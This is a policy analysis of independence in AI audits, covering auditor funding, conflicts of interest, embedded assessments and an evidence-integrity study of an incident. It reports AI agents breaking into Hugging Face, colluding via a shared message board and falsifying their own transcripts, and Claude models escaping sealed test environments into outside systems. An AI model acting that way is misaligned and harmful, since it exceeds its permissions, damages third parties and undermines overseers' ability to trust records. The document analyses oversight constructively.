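Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that this definition concerns only who controls the auditor, and suggest that the city add minimum grades for shared components and for evidence. They call this "a modest drafting change", but the city would also need staff who could judge whether a log deserved its grade. The change also would not address the Center for Democracy and Technology's complaint that the law is too narrow.

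ISO/IEC 42006 applies to bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's procedures for tasks such as assessing risks and assigning responsibility. It builds on general rules that forbid certification bodies from advising clients on the systems they certify. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that the standard regulates impartiality but not the integrity of the evidence or the components that auditor and client share. A certificate could show that Larkfield had a sensible procedure for testing models, but it would not confirm the 97% figure.

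The UK toolkit is mainly for self-assessment. It applies the Orange Book, the government's general guidance on risk management, to AI in the public sector. Some of its measures involve other people, such as testing by experts "independent from the AI project team" or by a separate team that can counter groupthink. It also includes logging and preserving material for forensic, regulatory or legal review.

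Ghanem and Al-Bander describe how a project team could record all these measures as done and lower its risk score even if the testers relied on the same family of AI model as the system itself and the operator could rewrite the preserved logs. They would grade those arrangements 0. They propose writing the three grades beside each measure in the team's risk workbook.

A colleague from another team may be independent enough when a team is trying to understand its own project. The missing grades matter more when someone else relies on the score, such as a senior official deciding whether the project should go ahead.

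### What the White House accord leaves undefined

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord at length. The signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
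2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The word "external" presumably excludes the company's own staff, but the phrase does not define which other business ties to the company would compromise an auditor's independence. It also does not specify what access or time the auditor gets, whether the public will see the findings, or what state the records must be in. "Auditor or evaluator" could cover an accounting firm that reviews procedures or a laboratory that tests models, which are quite different jobs.

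Business Standard's news explainer *US AI accord* reports that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, and that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies could therefore end up writing the standards for their own audits.

An arrangement between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture shows why the missing definition matters. In mid-September, about two weeks before the accord, Anthropic said that Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. According to NPR, Accenture already had a business relationship with a different part of Anthropic, to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies. The firms' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. When NPR asked for comment, Anthropic did not reply and Accenture pointed to the press releases.

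This does not show that Accenture's assessments will be lenient. The accord's wording would allow the arrangement, whereas the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would rule it out if the other business was significant. Under the Digital Services Act's approach, the answer would depend on whether the other work was related to what Accenture was auditing.

The accord also sets no minimum testing time, so an evaluator with no financial ties can still have too little time to find much. According to a SecureBio disclosure described by NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but ended up with four. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

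Some commercial auditors have criticised these omissions. Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, welcomes the accord in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article published in Fortune in November, but objects that it does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. As a result, two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. The article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance of the kind it discusses.

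Her examples are close to Larkfield's. A firm might help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts, independent review of the assessors' work, and reports that list what they left out. She also warns that smaller developers must be able to afford the process.

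Schellman would probably benefit from some of these rules. Minimum qualifications could favour established firms over small non-profits that know more about AI models, although Desai accepts that an assessment needs both kinds of expertise. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, openly argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless rivals. The auditors' commercial interest is a reason to examine the proposed rules closely, but anyone can confirm from the accord's text that the definitions are missing.

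A later meeting settled some dates but not the definitions. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report of 3 December 2026 carried by CNA, quotes a White House statement that the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December. Their board committees will aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The word "hire" makes clear that each company will appoint its own auditor and, presumably, pay it.

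The quoted statement omits the word "independent" before "external auditor". That may only be shorthand, since the accord itself has not changed. The order of the deadlines is more awkward, because the companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor to examine those controls. An auditor who started on time might have no agreed standard to apply, and would have to choose one or accept the company's.

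Mondaq's legal commentary *Trump's AI Accord* says that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that it imposes no penalties and designates no federal agency to supervise compliance. On 4 October, Trump named four officials to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. The accord also says that turning its steps into law may one day make sense.

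### Why rules cover organisations more closely than evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander's conclusion is right about evidence, since no instrument in the table requires records that would reveal tampering. The closest requirement in Article 31 is that notified bodies meet "suitable cybersecurity requirements", which protects the assessor's systems but not the provider's logs.

The conclusion is less accurate about organisations. The Digital Services Act, the notified-body rules and New York's law are specific about ties, but the White House accord is vague about both the auditor and the evidence. The AI Act lets providers assess themselves for most of the high-risk uses it lists, so the strict rules of Article 31 do not apply to those uses. Even the strict rules deal mainly with business relationships. A ban on consultancy, for example, would not cover close personal relationships with staff at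 AI companies, which, according to NPR, METR has disclosed for some people directly involved in one of its evaluations.

The difference probably arises partly because institutional independence is easier to enforce. A regulator can check an auditor's ownership, contracts and fees with ordinary legal powers, and courts know how to interpret them. Checking whether a log's witness is genuine takes rarer skills. Regulators have also paid little attention to technology inside audit firms. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, which found that none of the six largest firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality.

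Liability may be another reason. The European Commission's text requires a notified body to have legal personality and, unless the state assumes liability, to carry insurance. Anyone harmed by a careless assessment can then sue the organisation, and its insurer can cover the damages. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. If a certificate can protect a developer in court, the state needs to know who issued it and be able to withdraw the issuer's authority. AB 1405, another Californian bill of 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

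Another argument for the accord's approach, made by Mondaq, is that developers know things about their systems that regulators may not, and that a law prescribing every safeguard could soon be obsolete. This is a good reason not to write a particular chip or signature scheme into law, but a weaker reason to omit tamper-evidence altogether, because a rule can require that changes to a record leave a trace without specifying how.

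The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 already requires brokers to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or with a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. This counterexample from outside AI shows that a regulator can set requirements for the integrity of evidence across a whole industry. The rule would not necessarily earn a 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's evidence scale, because the broker can keep the trail without an outside witness.

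Regulators may also hesitate to demand more than the market can supply. Article 43 requires the European Commission to consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity before it extends notified-body assessment to hiring tools and the other uses that now rely on internal control. Strict rules on ties would also shrink an already small pool of auditors. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that the expertise needed "probably" means that people's careers have crossed. Stricter rules on records, by contrast, would mostly add work for developers.

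In the EU, such a rule might not need a new law, because the AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards that are overdue. A standard could make tamper-evident logging the normal way to satisfy Article 12. Under Article 43 as worded before the Omnibus, a provider of facial recognition that applied only part of the relevant standard would lose the right to assess its own system. It would have to either make its logs tamper-evident or have a notified body assess the system.

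## Whether the auditor's paymaster changes what is reported

Rules about who may hire and pay an auditor make sense only if hiring and payment affect what auditors report. If they do, a technically separate process cannot correct the bias, because an enclave and a witnessed log protect a biased opinion from tampering just as well as an honest one. Otherwise, institutional independence matters less, and Larkfield could hire any firm and focus on improving its records.

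An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to please the client, but could lose all its other clients if it is caught lying. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment outside AI, in which researchers changed how auditors got work and were paid, then checked their figures.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

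On paper, the system had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI audits. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At the average price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

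The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A control group of 240 carried on as before. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
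3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the control plants, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

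| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% of plants | 39% |
| Airborne particles just under the legal limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the control group, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, whereas 59% were over it in the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up figures showing a narrow pass, presumably because a wide one would attract more attention.

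The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many narrow passes. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement was not simply a result of better firms joining the new system.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution had also fallen in the group with the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

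### Four changes in one package

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from any one change, because every plant under the new system got all the changes. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonuses helped in the second year. But the results don't show what would have happened if the only change had been to pay the auditors from a central fund.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with a generous fee but no fear of back-checks could keep the money without doing the work, or take a bribe as well. Back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency, since plants would still hire them. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the readings. They also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's (2003) study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which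 higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

In the Gujarat control group, separate ownership, certification and rotation were not enough to keep auditors honest when the plant chose and paid the auditor and hardly anyone checked the figures. Gujarat therefore does not prove that the source of the fee corrupts auditors by itself.

Process independence would have helped with part of the problem, because a sealed meter that signed every reading would have made it much harder to invent numbers. But plants knew the audit dates in advance, so they could have turned down the boiler for the day, and an auditor hoping for next year's contract would have had little reason to come back unannounced. The regulator would then have been misled by a reading with a valid signature, much like Larkfield's 97%.

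### Two studies of credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues summarise a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) that compared the ratings two agencies gave to the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged the companies plausibly had more business at stake. A simple difference in method would not explain that pattern.

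They also describe a study by Griffin and Tang (2011) of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (bundles of debts sold as investments). The agency's internal surveillance team made more accurate judgements than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so the study gives some support for separating checkers from sales staff within a company. If Larkfield moved its evaluator service out of the product team, the service might well become more accurate while still lacking institutional independence.

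These studies are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the agencies or teams at random. Companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from other companies in ways that also affect their ratings. Still, the results are what one would expect if the prospect of business affects judgement.

### From factories to AI developers

The Gujarat control group resembles the market that the White House accord is likely to create. A developer will pick its auditor, pay the fee, and be free to switch next time. An auditor with a reputation for leniency would have an advantage, as in Gujarat.

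Some other features of the experiment carry over less well to AI audits. The back-checks worked because two teams with the same equipment should get roughly the same pollution reading. A second firm could repeat Larkfield's 2,000 requests in the same way. But an auditor may also have to judge whether a model would deceive its developers, or whether a safety plan is good enough, and honest experts can disagree about either question. Without a known right answer to compare against, it is also hard to calculate a bonus for accuracy.

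The audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, and a plant that didn't submit one risked closure. Audits of frontier AI developers are mostly voluntary, so even if a central fund paid for the audit of Larkfield, the company could punish a harsh auditor by refusing to let it back in. The drop in pollution also depended on the regulator's power to penalise plants based on the reports. The accord has no penalties, so honest AI audits might change developers' behaviour less.

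Assigning audits by lottery also depends on having enough auditors who can do the same job. The Gujarat experiment had 42 qualified audit firms in its first year. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised, so a lottery could assign a biosecurity laboratory to test a model's hacking ability.

However, AI evaluators may be harder to corrupt than auditors who sold reports for less than the measurements would have cost. Many are non-profits whose stated purpose is to prevent harm. Applying the 80% figure to AI audits would be a mistake, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors.

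However, one of their methods would transfer easily to AI audits. A regulator that collected many audits could look for scores bunched just above the pass mark. Bunching would not prove cheating, because developers might stop improving their models once they passed, but it would show the regulator which models to have retested.

### Who funds the evaluators

METR takes no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, with a little income from a contract with the European AI Office. It says it also cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an undated post by METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, describes a looser policy under which some employees, but not senior decision-makers, could donate as long as such gifts stayed below half of METR's funding.

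METR refuses developers' money, but its funding has still grown. In August 2026, according to METR's *Updates* page, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. This suggests that philanthropy can support evaluators, although donors can change their minds and METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

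Commercial evaluators are also growing. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that builds benchmarks for particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work, but said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

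Other organizations fall in between. Apollo Research charges for its work but refuses separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company. According to its *Support us* page, the research group Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also receives money from large AI companies such as Google.

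### Evaluators who take no fee

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI then let outside researchers investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR followed its usual policy by taking no payment from OpenAI but accepting free credits, and that it used roughly $400,000 worth.

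A footnote in the report is more revealing than the statement about payment. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators also changed emphasis and tone after hearing its comments, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

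The footnote is strong evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure without taking a fee, because the evaluators themselves reported the pressure. The report was still unflattering. It disclosed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The pressure seems to have affected the presentation more than the main facts. Measuring its influence properly, as the back-checks did in Gujarat, would require a second investigation by people who don't need developers' goodwill.

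The same problem arises in the agreements described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a post from 16 November 2026. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, describes the terms of Transluce's part in unusual detail. That part is a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

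Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. It can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations also intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI throughout the first assessment.

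Transluce has some protection. It controls the text of its report and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Some of OpenAI's controls are reasonable, since any company would want to screen outsiders before showing them its secrets.

Critics focus on the control OpenAI retains. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, and reports that it will also choose which employees Apollo's staff can speak to. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry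 it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the terms fall short of the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work.

Friendship can also influence an evaluator who takes no fee. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* how auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no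 more useful to them than none. An auditor who avoids getting close to the staff may therefore learn too little.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor who needs to interview employees depends on their feeling free to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

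Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property and denied having shared any. Wang said the dismissals signalled to other staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

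OpenAI denies this. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter, that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It declined to discuss the details.

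Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the three researchers allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company may have good grounds to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, but it could also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext.

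Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator, which would weaken an audit no matter who paid for it. The three researchers said their former colleagues were already afraid to speak. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would pull back from METR, but this has not happened so far. On 22 October METR reported that it and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities during a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. In November OpenAI included METR among its four assessors.

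### What each remedy would remove

Auditors can face pressure over their fees, next contract, other business and access to the company. Each common remedy addresses only some of these pressures.

| Remedy | Influence it removes | Influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A pooled levy pays the auditor | Larkfield's power to reward or punish the auditor through the fee | Pressure from developers as a group, if they can withdraw their money |
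| A third party assigns the auditor | Larkfield's ability to shop for a lenient firm | Hopes of selling Larkfield other services; friendship with its staff |
| The auditor has a fixed fee and a fixed term | Haggling over the result; dismissal halfway through | Hopes of reappointment, if Larkfield makes the next choice |
| The auditor may do no other business with the company | Fear of losing consulting work | Dependence on the audit fee and on access |
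| A law or contract guarantees access | Fear that Larkfield will shut out a critical auditor | Employees' reluctance to speak |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) combines several of these. Developers would pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company spending between $19 billion and $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Six such companies would raise between $60 million and $300 million, which looks ample compared with the $71 million METR raised.

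Under this plan, an assessor would no longer need to please Larkfield, but it might still hesitate to upset developers in general, since they would supply most of the money. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from both industry and civil society, but they suggest that the developers' Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and provide the first money. If contributions stayed voluntary, Larkfield could also leave the fund after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent that but would need a law.

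Their plan also rotates assessors who work with a single company. This limits friendship and long-term dependence, but it also sends away people who have just learned how the company works. The Gujarat control group had a three-year limit and still produced false reports, so rotation is no substitute for taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

To show why other business matters, Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. A bar on other business would have removed the consulting fees, but Enron would still have paid for the audit.

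Some governments are turning to licences. CNBC reports that California's governor signed two bills in September 2026, one setting up a framework for "independent verification organisations" and the other creating a state register of AI auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also provides for such organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom helped to draft language for the federal bill, argues that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Auditors could lose their licences for false reporting, but Gujarat's auditors could have lost their certificates too. The threat of losing a licence is credible only if somebody repeats enough of the work to catch a false report.

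None of the arrangements for paying an auditor would make Larkfield's engineers talk to one. To address this, Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate against them, but as described, these measures protect assessors rather than employees. An employee in Korbak's position would need similar protection, with an exception for genuine leaks and someone other than the employer to decide what counts as one.

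## Whether an outside auditor can rely on the company's own evidence

An auditor with secure funding, no other ties to the company and a legal right to interview its engineers would still get most of the evidence from the company. The company keeps the logs, runs the servers that hold the model, and knows which employees worked on what. It can hand over only some of the records, offer a well-behaved version of the model for testing, or choose which staff the auditor meets.

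People disagree about how much it damages an audit when the company selects the evidence. Some think a competent auditor can cope by comparing records, asking for whatever seems missing, and reporting any refusal. Others reply that auditors can't ask for records they don't know exist, and that an honest opinion about selected evidence could even do harm, because readers will trust it more than they would trust the company.

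### METR's six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of both views, because Wijk and colleagues describe their working conditions in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, and joined as METR's contractor. OpenAI gave them two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited them back for two days in early August and two in mid-August to answer questions and fill gaps they had found in the data.

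OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Six were close to questions METR had proposed in an earlier post about investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour.

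The agreement left out three other topics from METR's post: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". This claim is unproven, and METR's report cannot help anyone judge it, because the investigators had agreed not to look for a wider pattern.

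The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. That is a fair reason to accept a narrow, six-day job, provided that readers don't mistake the result for a full investigation.

### What the investigators checked

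OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. It had found them by searching for signs of intrusion, which is a reasonable way to find the attackers but reveals little about agents that saw the plan and declined to join. When the investigators pointed out the limits of this data, OpenAI provided a second set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board during the incident. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

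The investigators then tested how complete the new set of transcripts was. They drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but included a little over 90% of the activity itself because most transcripts had small pieces missing.

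A sample of 100 messages gives only a rough estimate. If the investigators had traced 92 of them, for example, the true share could plausibly have been from 85% to 96%. A more serious limit is that OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. The test shows that the transcripts account for most of the messages, but it could not detect an agent missing from both.

The investigators relied on OpenAI to some degree for each of their main conclusions about the data:

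| Question | What the investigators did | What they took from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did the transcripts cover the agents involved? | Traced 100 random messages to their authors | Both sets of records |
| Had anyone redacted the transcripts? | Noticed no sign of it | A statement that they were unredacted |
| When did each action happen? | Worked out approximate times | Exact times for 20 actions, to check the method |
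| Did agents also communicate elsewhere? | Searched the transcripts and found a small minority of messages | An estimate that the main board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the same software |
| What was the main model for? | Read its transcripts but could not query it | A statement that it was a research model not intended for production |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so even its own researchers could not use it. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant nobody outside the company could try to reproduce the behaviour.

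Agents had tampered with some of the evidence, falsifying entries in over 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not rule out changes to the message board, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. They thought such changes unlikely, since they had seen agents try to delete messages but never succeed.

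The investigators also depended on AI agents to read most of the material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They spot-checked the results where they could. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and some time passed before anyone noticed. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, cites this investigation as an example of why the tools evaluators use to read such records need evaluating too.

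The private version of the report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked where they had done so. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. Readers have to take that on trust, but the assurance comes from the investigators rather than from OpenAI.

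Some readers thought the terms too generous to the company. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to allow the kind of access that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gets after a crash. Alternatively, the commenter wanted lawmakers to require such access after serious incidents. The investigators praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and collecting data during a busy period.

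The investigation gives each side some support. The outsiders asked for more transcripts and got more than four times as many as the 285 OpenAI had first provided, and they found a way to estimate what was still missing. But OpenAI was free to refuse, in which case the report would have relied on only the original 285.

### FrontierMath and the ownership of a test

An auditor who brings their own test depends less on the company's records. In the FrontierMath case, however, the company owned the test.

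FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024 to measure what AI models can do. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for them.

In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 but got an answer only shortly before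 the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that, according to Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu, OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Besiroglu said Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start. In a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI accepted that its contract had limited what it could say, but wrote that it should have made openness with contributors a condition of signing.

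None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise. But outsiders could not check whether it had kept it.

The 50 withheld solutions were meant to reduce this problem. A much higher score on the problems with known solutions than on these 50 would suggest that a model had learned the answers. But a modest gap could be luck, because if a model solved a quarter of the 50, its score would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. OpenAI would also have the problem statements, and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

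The set was not ready when people first cited it as a safeguard. *bruce's shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew attention to a clarification that the set did not exist yet, although earlier comments from Epoch AI could give the impression that it did. In the January statement, Epoch AI was still "finalizing" the set.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part, and to disclose both to the public without being asked. Such disclosure lets readers discount a result. A stronger remedy would be for the evaluator to own the questions and keep them from the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy for this purpose.

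### Tests that reached real systems

An outside organisation can also make mistakes. In 2026, evaluations run with Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for security risks, reached real systems because of a misconfiguration. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had then got into the systems of outside organisations. METR is now investigating.

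Institutional independence does not prevent errors in setting up a test environment. Irregular is a separate organisation from the developers whose models it tests, but the test environment was still unsafe because somebody left a network connection open.

Such a mistake also affects the evidence. If a model is supposed to work in a sealed environment but can look things up online, its score may reflect how well it searches. The testers may not realise this until they read the transcripts.

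Attestation would not reveal an accidental route out of the test environment if the approved configuration contained it. A better precaution is to run a harmless program in the environment that tries to reach outside addresses, and to start the test only if every attempt fails. Ideally, a second team would choose the addresses, since the people who built the environment may overlook the same route when choosing what to test.

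### More access in exchange for the company's terms

Embedding an auditor in the company is an attempt to solve the problem of the company selecting the evidence the auditor sees. An embedded auditor can watch a model develop over months and ask the engineers what happened. In exchange, the auditor works in the company's offices, often on its devices, and accepts its rules about what information may be shared outside.

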